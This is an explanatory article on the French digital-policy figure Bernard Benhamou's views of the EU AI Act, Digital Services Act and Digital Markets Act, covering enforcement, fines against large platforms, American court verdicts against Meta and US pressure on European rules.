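# Bernard Benhamou on the EU AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and platform power

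## Bernard Benhamou and the three European laws

Bernard Benhamou is a former French internet official and negotiator, now secretary general of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique, a French institute that publishes reports on digital policy. He favours the European Union's rules for large technology companies, but thinks Europe enforces them too weakly to change what American platforms do. He also thinks the rules will fail unless Europe builds up its own technology companies.

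The three laws are EU regulations, which bind companies directly in all 27 member states. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content, recommendation systems and risks to society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets fixed fair-competition rules for the largest platforms. The AI Act bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for others according to their risk.

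Benhamou put his view most bluntly in April 2026, under oath, before a committee of inquiry of the lower house of the French parliament. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether the real problem was applying European law, since American companies operating in Europe were already subject to it. He answered that in reality the American companies are not regulated, because no sanction has managed to influence how they work, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 19* (2026). He judges regulation by its effect on the companies' conduct, and does not dispute that the law covers them. Someone who judges it by the legal duties it imposes, or by the number of investigations and fines, could accept most of his facts and still reject his claim that the companies are not regulated.

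### His career and the 2006 article

Between 2003 and 2006 Benhamou worked alongside the French ambassador at the World Summit on the Information Society, the United Nations summit where governments argued over who should run the internet. He describes himself as the ambassador's sherpa, the aide who prepares a negotiation. He also served as France's interministerial delegate for internet uses. In a March 2025 parliamentary debate, reproduced in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2025), he said that he had aimed in that post to help people gain access to new technologies, and that access had since gone much too far, above all for the young. The Institut de la souveraineté numérique dates from 2015. He still has some contact with government. He said that a minister had called on him for a mission on digital sovereignty a few months before the 2026 hearing.

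On both occasions he also cited his experience of drafting regulation. He told the deputies that he had written regulatory texts at French, European and UN level, and that this was how he knew regulation is not enough. He did not name the texts or claim to have helped write the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act. His experience as a negotiator and official makes him more credible on how governments write rules and lose interest in applying them than on what a particular article permits or how large a particular market share is.

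His best-known claim concerns the term "digital sovereignty", which means the ability of a state, or of Europe, to decide for itself about the technology it depends on. Benhamou told the committee that the first known use of the French expression, "souveraineté numérique", is at the end of an article he wrote with a colleague for the journal *Politique étrangère*. The article is Benhamou and Sorbier's *Sovereignty and Digital Networks* (2006), from the autumn issue. Laurent Sorbier had advised Prime Minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin on the information society. The abstract deals with the problems of the summit, chiefly American control over the management of domain names, the addresses people use to find websites. It presents the European Union as the defender of an interoperable, accessible and neutral internet.

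In the closing lines, which he read out at the hearing, the authors predicted that the basic instruments of sovereignty would soon be inseparable from the tools of technological power, and added that a democratic project must underpin those technologies. The passage supports his account of himself as someone who raised the subject early. Confirming his claim that nobody used the expression before 2006 would take a search of earlier writing, and he presented none to the committee.

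### What the laws require, and of whom

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to services that carry or store other people's content, including internet access providers, web hosts, marketplaces, social networks and search engines. A service's duties depend on its role and size. Every host must give users a way to report illegal content. Online platforms must not use "dark patterns", which are misleading designs that push users towards choices they would not otherwise make. They also must not target advertising by profiling people on sensitive data such as their health or religion. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the risks their services create for society and submit to independent audits. According to the European Parliament's summary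 of the law, they must also let users receive recommendations without profiling.

At the hearing Benhamou referred to the DSA, in shorthand, as the law on hate speech. Hate speech is one of many kinds of illegal content the DSA covers, and other European and national laws define what is illegal. The DSA also requires audits and sets rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which content a platform shows to whom and how widely. These requirements are the part of the law closest to Benhamou's own concerns, and they govern how a platform works even when every post on it is lawful.

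National regulators and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforce the DSA. Each member state names a national regulator as its Digital Services Coordinator. In Ireland, where several American platforms have their European headquarters, the coordinator is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement* describes its role. The Commission supervises the very large services. It has sole charge of the extra duties that apply only to them and shares the rest with the national regulators. Under Article 74, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the Commission may fine a very large service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law intentionally or negligently.

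The DMA covers far fewer companies. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission designates because other businesses must go through their platforms to reach customers. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten kinds of service that can make a company a gatekeeper, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. It then sets numerical tests. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if:

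- its turnover in the EU reached €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its market value averaged at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states;
- that service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU;
- it met those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that passes the tests must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company may argue that it should not be designated despite its size, but it must show why. The Commission can also designate a smaller company after a market investigation. Once the Commission has listed a service, the gatekeeper has six months to comply.

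Under the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from its different services unless the user consents. It may not rank its own products above similar ones from competitors, and it must let users install apps and app stores from other companies. A gatekeeper with a messaging service must open that service's basic functions to rivals that request it. Only the Commission can enforce the law. National competition authorities may investigate a suspected breach, but they must hand over the investigation once the Commission opens a case. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% if the company commits the same or a similar breach, in the same service, within eight years of an earlier decision against it.

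The AI Act bases its duties on what an AI system does, so it can apply to small firms as well as large ones. It covers those who put AI systems or models on the European market, wherever they are based (see the consolidated wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and organisations that use such systems in their work. It bans some practices outright, including the systematic scoring of individuals, which Benhamou cited at the hearing as an example of what separates Europe from China. For "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, the law requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models, the large models on which others build their products.

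Much of this does not apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 but also prohibited more practices, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The amendment also changed who enforces the law. National authorities still supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models. It now also oversees systems that a company builds on its own group's model, and AI inside very large platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include AI for law enforcement, border management and the courts. A gatekeeper that adds its own chatbot to its very large social network therefore deals mainly with the Commission under all three laws. For such companies, Benhamou's complaint that the political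 will to apply European law is missing applies largely to the Commission.

The AI Act sets two main ceilings on fines. A company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3%, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). The European Commission itself can fine makers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, under its *Article 101*.

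### The ceilings for a company with €100 billion in turnover

Take a company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion in the preceding year, and suppose that all three laws apply to it. The percentages then give these maximum fines:

| Law | Type of breach | Ceiling | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Breach by a very large platform or search engine | 6% | €6 billion |
| DMA | First breach by a gatekeeper | 10% | €10 billion |
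| DMA | Repeated breach in the same service within eight years | 20% | €20 billion |
| AI Act | Prohibited practice | 7% or €35 million | €7 billion |
| AI Act | Most other breaches, including those by makers of general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million | €3 billion |

The AI Act's fixed sums of €35 million and €15 million do not affect a company this large, because they exceed 7% and 3% of turnover only when turnover is below €500 million. The percentages apply to worldwide turnover, so money the company earns in the United States or Asia greatly raises the ceiling for a breach in Europe.

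Under the DMA, the Commission may also charge a company that refuses to comply up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Our example company takes in about €274 million a day, so the charge could reach €13.7 million a day, or €5 billion over a year.

These figures are upper limits, and the Commission cannot simply pick the largest. Under the DMA, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company had done it before. Benhamou told the committee that the most severe sanctions in the DSA and the DMA have never been applied. Even if he is right, the Commission can apply the law correctly by imposing a fine well below the limit, though that fine may be too small to change the company's behaviour.

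### Where his views are on record

The hearing of 2 April 2026 is the most reliable source for Benhamou's views. It lasted nearly 80 minutes, before a committee investigating France's dependence on foreign digital technology, and Chatelain pressed him repeatedly, particularly on whether large European companies would behave just like the American ones. He was under oath to tell the truth as he knew it, but his figures could still be wrong. He put the European market share of the three largest American cloud companies at 77% in March 2025 and 72% in April 2026. The market may have changed in between, but he gave no source for either figure. He himself told the committee that someone should verify another figure, the share of American federal purchasing that goes to small firms.

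The debate of 4 March 2025 was less formal, and Benhamou was not under oath. The centrist group Les Démocrates had requested it, on AI strategy for France and Europe. The two invited speakers each had five minutes to open and two minutes for each answer. Benhamou argued that no regulatory measure will hold without an industrial policy, meaning public action to build up chosen industries. He did not mention the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act by name, so the debate is a limited source on the laws themselves.

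The other speaker, Jean-Marie Cavada, did name the DSA and the DMA. Cavada is a former member of the European Parliament and an ally of Benhamou, and he chairs the Institut des droits fondamentaux numériques (Institute for Fundamental Digital Rights). He told the deputies that American leaders were refusing to accept the two laws, referring to public declarations. A year later, Benhamou made the stronger claim that former colleagues at the US State Department had told him of an order to block the European laws. His claim rests on private conversations with people he did not name. Cavada also called it a serious folly to think that regulation is the enemy of innovation, and said regulation and investment must work together. Benhamou agrees, but he also expects that without industrial investment, companies will get around the rules or governments will find them unenforceable.

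Their two institutes also published a joint report on AI and human rights in 2025, *Intelligence artificielle (IA) : enjeux et perspectives pour les droits humains en Europe*. According to the French news site ElectronLibre, the report is meant to inform the work of French and European institutions on regulation and industrial policy. Because it presents the views of both institutes, its recommendations can be attributed to Benhamou personally only where he has made the same point himself.

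The remaining sources are press articles and a 2019 interview. The interview shows his earlier thinking about platforms but not his views on the three laws, because the Commission proposed the DSA and the DMA in 2020 and the AI Act in 2021.

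## What Benhamou wants the law to do about platforms

Benhamou's oldest complaint about platforms is that competition authorities judge them by price. In *Competition and digital technology*, an interview with Dardayrol and Mantienne (2019) for a French journal, he contrasted platforms with the telephone network. France had made its former telephone monopoly open the last stretch of line into people's homes to rival operators. That helped bring down prices, which were then the main thing regulators looked at. Social networks and search engines charge their users nothing, so regulators can learn little from price about how powerful these companies have become.

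The argument works better for users than for advertisers, because advertisers pay and an authority can examine what they are charged. Benhamou offered no measure to replace price, but he wanted regulators to study how business models spread and how a few companies come to dominate a market.

His main example was Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. Citing the economist Tommaso Valletti, he said Facebook had misled the Commission by promising to keep the two services' personal data separate and then combining it. His account is largely accurate. The Commission approved the purchase in 2014 and fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving misleading information about whether it could match users' accounts across the two services.

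By 2026 Benhamou had added Instagram to his criticism. He told the committee of inquiry that Europe had let Facebook absorb both services and build a de facto monopoly over the data of billions of people. Instagram had almost no revenue when Facebook bought it in 2012, so the purchase fell below the turnover thresholds for EU merger review and the Commission never examined it. This helps his argument, because the thresholds excluded a free service with tens of millions of users.

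Because fines come years after a merger, Benhamou asked in 2019 for interim measures that would suspend a merger until the companies had exhausted every appeal. This would stop companies from combining their data before the courts rule, but it would also prevent many harmless deals, since few sellers can wait that long.

The DMA deals with part of this. Its tests for gatekeepers don't depend on price, and its consent rule for combining personal data covers what Benhamou accused Facebook of doing. But it gives the Commission no general power to freeze a merger.

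Benhamou wants looser merger control for European companies. He told the committee that the Commission had ruled out European mergers for fear of higher prices, and asked whether higher prices were really worse than dependence on foreign companies. So in his view, the focus on price makes regulators too lenient with free American services and too strict with European groups. He wants them to weigh the loss of European innovation too, which is much harder to measure.

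### Rival AI systems on the same platform

In the March 2025 debate, the deputy Laurent Croizier complained that Google was tying its AI system, Gemini, to tools that were already near-monopolies. He also cited Apple Intelligence and Grok, the chatbot on X. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he asked whether the law should require a choice of AI systems inside such tools, and whether it should force the companies to split their activities. Benhamou answered yes, and said that what Croizier described was called functional separation.

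Croizier's question had mixed two remedies. Under functional separation, Google would keep Gemini and Android, its phone operating system, but would have to let phone owners choose a rival assistant and give that rival the same access to the phone as Gemini. In a break-up, Google would have to sell one of the two. Benhamou's explanation fits the milder remedy. He spoke of making Apple open its devices to competing apps and of stopping platforms from imposing their own technology. He did not mention forced sales.

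Functional separation leaves the owner with a reason to favour its own product, so a regulator has to keep checking. Benhamou described the practical difficulty of separation in 2019, recalling that when the Commission told Microsoft to separate its Internet Explorer browser from Windows, the company replied in effect that the two were too tightly integrated. A company that builds an AI assistant deep into its operating system can give the same answer. Benhamou expects platforms to fight such rules to the end.

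Much of what he asked for is already law for the largest companies. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must let users change the default assistant on its operating system, and must give other companies' services free access to the same device features that its own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services this access on Android. The duty covers operating systems and virtual assistants but does not oblige a social network to host a competitor's chatbot, so it would not solve the problem Croizier saw with X and Grok.

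The DMA also allows the Commission to break up a gatekeeper as a last resort. If the Commission issues at least three non-compliance decisions against it within eight years, and the company has kept or strengthened its position, the Commission can impose structural remedies, including the sale of part of the business.

### Amplification and the advertising model

Benhamou told the deputies in 2025 that the power of TikTok, X and Instagram to decide which posts to amplify is more dangerous than harmful posts, and urged them not to think about censorship only in terms of content. He said that platforms sometimes boost a post by a factor of more than 1,000, and that outsiders do not know how much a platform boosts a given post. He gave the example of X, where he said every user will at some point face a barrage of opinions from its owner, Elon Musk.

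A harmful post does little damage if only ten people see it, and the recommendation algorithm determines whether it reaches ten people or ten million. Rules on illegal content also don't cover lawful posts, which include most political opinions. But Benhamou gave no figures on how often X shows Musk's posts to people who do not follow him, so his example illustrates this power without establishing how far X uses it. He wanted citizens, their representatives and experts to monitor these systems, which he called "qualified transparency". The DSA's audits could serve that purpose, though he said Europe had not used them.

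At the 2026 hearing, Benhamou criticized the business model of platforms that sell advertising. They earn more the longer people stay, so they profit from features that make it hard to leave. He said that most of the Commission's penalties had punished abuses of a dominant position, and that Europe had not dared to attack the business model itself. He compared challenging that model to the fight against the tobacco companies. In 2019 he had already called a model built on personal data and close targeting economically predatory and politically dangerous.

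The charge goes too far, because the DSA already restricts targeted advertising. In February 2026, two months before Benhamou testified, the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations breached the DSA because of their addictive design. He is right that neither step stops a platform from making money by holding people's attention.

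Benhamou told the committee that Europe should pursue several measures at once. He wants more group lawsuits, with public authorities supporting the plaintiffs, restrictions for minors, which French members of parliament were then trying to introduce, and laws that change the platforms' business models. The last proposal matters most to his argument but is the vaguest, because he did not say whether he meant a ban on targeted advertising, a ban on features such as autoplay, or something else.

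He also wants Europe to ban TikTok unless its ownership and technology are separated from China. He said that he had recommended this to an earlier parliamentary inquiry into the app. In 2025 he contrasted TikTok with Douyin, the version available in China, which he described as mainly educational and limited to forty minutes a day for young people. A new owner would control the recommendation algorithm but could go on selling advertising in the same way. The ban would therefore address his worry about foreign interference much better than his worry about addiction.

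### The American verdicts

Benhamou pointed to New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as a model of what Europe could do. By his account, the court had decided that a company takes on editorial responsibility when its algorithm amplifies or plays down content, and that it is also responsible for deliberately trying to addict its users. He thought the sums were small but the precedent was devastating. He spoke nine days after the first New Mexico verdict, and several larger decisions have followed.

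| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Legal ground | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, 24 March | Jury | Misleading statements and unconscionable trade practices | $375 million |
| California, 25 March | Jury | Negligent design of Instagram and YouTube | $6 million |
| New Mexico, 6 August | Judge | Public nuisance | $567 million |
| New Mexico, October | Judge, after a jury's findings | Misleading users about privacy and the handling of hate speech | $25 billion |

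JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026) reports that the March verdict in New Mexico rests on the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. Jurors agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements about child safety and had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices, DW reported. Neither finding makes Meta the editor of the content it recommends. The jury awarded $375 million at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. The state had sought about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026).

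The California case is closer to what Benhamou described, at least on addiction. A young woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers attacked features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications. This allowed them to avoid Section 230, the American law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The jury found that Meta and Google had designed their services negligently, and ordered Meta to pay 70% of the compensation, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026).

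Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June. She pointed out that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. So the plaintiff won by keeping editorial responsibility out of the case. Benhamou seems to have conflated the two trials and added a finding that neither jury made.

The verdicts have not set a precedent in the strict sense either, because a trial court's decision does not bind other courts, though an appeal court could set one. Meta has appealed the California verdict, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In a separate federal case, the American privacy group EPIC explains, the Ninth Circuit appeals court dismissed a Meta appeal involving Section 230 as premature, so it did not decide how far the law's protection reaches.

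A state attorney general brought the New Mexico case, and one person brought the California case, which was a test case for thousands of similar claims. Neither was a class action, although Chatelain used that term and Benhamou agreed that Europe needs more such lawsuits.

The August ruling is the most useful one for a European legislator. It decided the state's public nuisance claim, and the $567 million will fund a programme on young people's mental health (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. He ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots. But he did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, because competitors use them too and limits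 on Meta alone would harm the company (ABC News, 2026, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*). The EU can avoid that problem by passing a law that covers the whole industry. The judge's orders protect only children in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal.

Benhamou was right about the money when he spoke. Even after the August ruling, the two child-safety awards against Meta in New Mexico totaled $942 million, compared with the company's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). That is about six days' profit. But the sums are no longer small, because Meta also agreed in August to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory, and in October it received the $25 billion privacy penalty, which it says it will appeal, according to Claims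 Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

In the August settlements, Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Benhamou judges any sanction by whether it changes conduct, so the settlements support his position better than the verdict he cited. The states obtained the settlements without any ruling that Meta is an editor.

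### The case against the rules

Free-market critics of the DSA and the DMA argue first that companies must pay for audits, risk assessments and legal advice whether or not these prevent any harm. The DMA binds few European companies directly, but many sell through gatekeepers' app stores and advertise on their networks. If a gatekeeper has to separate its services or use less data, those companies may get worse tools. If it holds a product back from Europe to avoid legal risk, they get it later than their American rivals. Critics add that people often like integrated products, and that the DMA forbids some kinds of integration without requiring the Commission to prove harm in each case. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness Benhamou often cites, shares some of this concern. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators.

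Benhamou replied at the hearing that leaving the market alone might be tenable if everyone played by the same rules, but that the Americans and the Chinese do not. He cited Draghi's figures, which put trade at over 50% of GDP in Europe, 37% in China and 27% in the United States. His reply addresses the case against all intervention, but not the narrower complaint that a particular legal obligation costs European firms more than it brings them.

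He came nearer to that in 2019, when he cited Paul Nemitz, a Commission adviser, for the idea that data protection might help European industry recover. Benhamou added that Europe should treat it as a lever and a label instead of a burden. His ally Cavada argued in 2025 that the highway code had not prevented a car industry and that aviation rules had not prevented Airbus. Those examples show that an industry can grow under regulation, which few critics deny, but they are little help in judging whether the benefits of the DSA and the DMA outweigh the burdens they impose.

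The free-speech objection concerns rules on amplification. On this view, choosing what to show first is a form of expression, like an editor's choice of front page. An authority that can punish a platform for amplifying lawful posts can influence which opinions reach the public without banning any of them, and a platform that fears a large fine will show less of whatever might lead to one. Meta and Google made a related argument in California, that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects publishers who carry lawful speech. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, Kuhl rejected it because the evidence tied the harm to design features, regardless of the content.

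That distinction helps only some of Benhamou's proposals. The objection has little force against a limit on autoplay, which applies whatever a post says. It is strong against a rule to reduce the prominence of Musk's opinions on X, because that rule would regulate opinions. Treating platforms as editors could even help his opponents, since free-speech law protects an editor's freedom to choose what to publish.

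Benhamou does not answer the objection directly in the 2019 interview or in either parliamentary appearance. His remark that censorship is not only about content suggests one possible reply, that a company which secretly ranks opinions already controls speech and that public oversight would reduce this control. Cavada replied in 2025 that publishers of news are legally liable when they harm others, and that freedom of expression requires responsibility. Neither man said who should decide when a platform has amplified a lawful opinion too much.

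## Why he says the rules are not enforced, and what he would add

Chatelain offered Benhamou several explanations for weak enforcement: heavy lobbying, Ireland's dependence on the companies it hosts, long procedures, and fines that may be too small. Benhamou put a lack of political will first. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, he said Europe had never imposed the heaviest penalties, those based on worldwide turnover, and had never used its power to audit algorithms. He added that the fines it did impose had not changed how any company works.

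He also explained why governments hold back from enforcing the rules. He said that Ireland is a hostage of the companies based there, that Washington has given an order to block the European laws, and that European governments fear a "kill switch", meaning the United States could cut off American digital services for a chosen person, organisation or country.

Readers can check most of what he said about fines and audits against public records. His account of motives is harder to check, because a government that avoids enforcing rules out of fear seldom admits it.

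### The fines and the open cases

These are the main fines under the two laws up to December 2026:

| Company | Law | Date | Fine | Share of the legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | DMA | April 2025 | €500 million | about 1.4% |
| Meta | DMA | April 2025 | €200 million | about 1.3% |
| X | DSA | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | unknown |
| AliExpress | DSA | 20 July 2026 | €550 million | about 7% |
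| Google (Search) | DMA | 23 July 2026 | €460 million | about 1.3% |
| Google (Play Store) | DMA | 23 July 2026 | €430 million | about 1.2% |

The shares are estimates based on published turnover. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $403 billion (€356 billion) in 2025. The DMA ceiling of 10% was therefore about €36 billion for each decision, and €460 million is 1.3% of that. The figure for AliExpress assumes that the DSA's 6% ceiling applies to the turnover of its parent, Alibaba (roughly €125 billion).

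Benhamou was right that Europe had not come near the heaviest penalties, and it still has not. But only the first three fines in the table predate his testimony. Xinhua reported in *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) that the Google penalty is the largest under the DMA, and Stan reported in *AliExpress fine* (2026) that the AliExpress fine is the largest under the DSA.

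X is harder to judge because it is private and does not publish its turnover. A fine of €120 million is the full 6% for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, but a tiny share for one the size of Google. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Thierry Breton* (2026), Breton, the European commissioner who oversaw the drafting of the DSA, called it derisory for companies worth hundreds or thousands of billions, a description that fits Apple or Google better than X.

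Breton testified under oath before the same committee, 13 days after Benhamou. He too thought the laws were being applied too slowly, but he partly blamed procedure. He said from memory that the DMA gives the Commission about a year to finish a case, while the DSA sets no time limit, and that companies with the best law firms take advantage of this. He wanted the DSA amended to include a deadline. He also said that investigations he had opened before resigning in September 2024 were still running. Breton has a stake in saying that the laws are sound and only their application is at fault, and he was in charge of enforcing the DSA for its first year, when the Commission fined nobody.

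The open cases bear him out on speed:

| Company | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Risks from its chatbot Grok, including sexualised images of children | Under investigation |
| TikTok | The "For You" feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding, 3 December 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |

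In a preliminary finding, the European Commission tells a company what it thinks the company did wrong. The company can then read the file and reply before the Commission makes any decision. In April 2024, the Commission opened the proceedings against Meta that cover scam advertisements, and it needed more than two and a half years to reach this stage. Appeals add more time. The Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in a competition case over Android in 2018, and the EU's highest court dismissed Google's last appeal only in July 2026.

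### What the companies changed

Benhamou's claim that no sanction has influenced the companies goes too far. The Commission fined Meta in April 2025 for making users choose between paying and letting the company combine their data for advertising. In December 2025, Meta agreed to offer Europeans a third option from January 2026, advertising based on less personal data. That change affects the advertising model itself, and Meta agreed to it before Benhamou testified.

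Later, in July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, MediaPost reported. In November Meta avoided a fine by promising to make illegal posts easier to report, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner said users no longer needed up to 20 clicks to report one.

The second Meta case would not appear in a count of fines. Breton said his staff had often preferred to explain a problem to a platform and get it corrected without a penalty. But a plan may not be carried out, and X is asking a court to annul its fine. Improving a reporting button also doesn't change the feed. Benhamou could fairly say that Europe has changed particular practices but not the business model.

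### Audits

His claim about audits is wrong as he stated it. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and they published the first reports in 2024. The Commission can also demand information about an algorithm. In January 2025, more than a year before the hearing, it ordered X to hand over internal documents on its recommendation system. Breton said that he and his staff had recruited nearly 170 highly qualified people, and that the Commission could decipher the platforms' algorithms.

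The Commission has since told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Benhamou had said this kind of scrutiny was missing. The Commission's finding is preliminary.

His complaint has more force against the risk reports that companies write about themselves. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok, the chatbot built into its network. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Users then generated and spread at least 23,000 such images with Grok in late 2025 and early 2026. Vergnolle concludes that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving out built-in services at will. She agrees with Benhamou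 that the rules are not enforced, but doubts that Europe needs new provisions more than it needs to enforce the existing ones.

### Ireland

Benhamou told the committee that Ireland returns the fines imposed on large American companies because it fears the companies will leave, but he gave no example. The claim cannot be right for the DSA and DMA fines in the table, because the Commission imposes them and the money goes into the EU budget. The Commission notes in its Google Search decision that an Irish subsidiary, Google Ireland, provides Google's services in the EU, but this did not give Ireland any authority over the fine.

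He may have had two other Irish cases in mind, though neither involves giving a fine back. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland fought the order in court on Apple's side, lost in 2024 and collected the money. The Irish data protection authority has also fined American companies billions of euros under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, but most of the money remains unpaid while the companies appeal.

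The wider point, that Ireland's dependence weakened enforcement, is easier to defend. Breton said the companies had settled in the most accommodating countries, notably Ireland, because the country of the head office used to regulate them. He thought this was one reason they opposed the new laws, which moved supervision of the largest platforms to Brussels. If he is right, the DSA and the DMA have already removed much of the problem Benhamou described, though it persists in data protection.

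### Pressure from Washington

The order that Benhamou's former State Department colleagues described to him concerned the GDPR, the DSA, the DMA and the Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing. Journalists have seen documents that support much of this. Reuters' *Rubio orders US diplomats to launch lobbying blitz against Europe's tech law* (2025) reports that a State Department cable of 4 August 2025, signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, told American diplomats in Europe to build opposition to the DSA, on the stated grounds that it stifles free speech and imposes costs on American companies. Five weeks before Benhamou testified, Satter and Alper reported for Reuters that a second cable, dated 18 February 2026, ordered diplomats to lobby against foreign rules on how American companies handle people's data.

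The cables order lobbying, which is weaker than blocking, since American diplomats cannot stop the Commission from applying a European law. But other parts of the US government applied pressure of their own:

- **Tariffs.** In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Breton testified that the highest American authorities had explicitly weighed the survival of the European laws against higher customs duties.
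- **Visa bans.** On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the X fine, Breton learned that he could no longer enter the United States. Washington banned four campaigners against online hate and disinformation at the same time. Breton noted the timing but did not claim that the fine had caused the ban.
- **The courts.** In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case against its fine at the EU's General Court, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. It accused the Commission of overreach against American companies outside its jurisdiction.

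So Benhamou's claim about American intentions is well founded, but it is less clear whether the pressure works. The Commission fined X four months after the first cable and Google the following summer. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission was ready to defend the X fine in court, and that a DSA case would not change anything in the wider relationship with Washington. AliExpress, which is Chinese, was fined a much larger share of the maximum than Apple, Meta or Google. That is consistent with the Commission going easier on American companies, but it is one case, under a different law, about the sale of illegal and unsafe products.

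Pressure may also lead the Commission to delay cases or never open them, which a list of fines would not show. Breton mentioned press speculation about whether the Digital Omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act, was a concession to Washington, but he declined to say whether he believed it. He also recalled that colleagues in the Commission with strong Atlantic loyalties had opposed including the DSA's strongest measure, a temporary closure ordered by a judge when a platform refuses to correct a breach. That was before Trump returned to office, so American pressure since 2025 cannot fully explain European caution.

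### The kill switch

Benhamou said that a magistrate of the International Criminal Court had already experienced the kill switch. He gave no name, but the description fits Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Guillou has said that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts. American sanctions law forbids companies to serve anyone on the list, so no separate order was needed to cut him off. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him too, though Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court itself.

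These cases show that the US government can cut a European resident off from everyday digital services without involving any European court. Cutting off a ministry or a country would be a far larger step. It would harm the American companies' sales and give every other customer a reason to leave.

Events since the hearing have made the risk seem more likely. In July 2026 Rubio told diplomats in a cable to counter the idea that Washington can switch off American technology abroad (Stanciuc, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears*, 2026). The cable followed temporary American restrictions on foreign access to advanced AI models, according to La Nación's *Marco Rubio niega tener un “interruptor de apagado” sobre la IA* (2026). Those restrictions will make it hard for Washington to convince its allies that it would never restrict their access.

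None of this proves that the threat has softened a European decision. Benhamou said it weighs on European governments, but he did not name a case that any of them had dropped or delayed because of it. His argument is more plausible for decisions about cloud computing, where a cut-off could stop a hospital or tax office from working, than for a fine on a social network.

### European companies as the real sanction

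Benhamou concluded that the only real sanction would be European companies able to counterbalance the American ones, so he ties regulation to industrial policy. He made four proposals for that policy.

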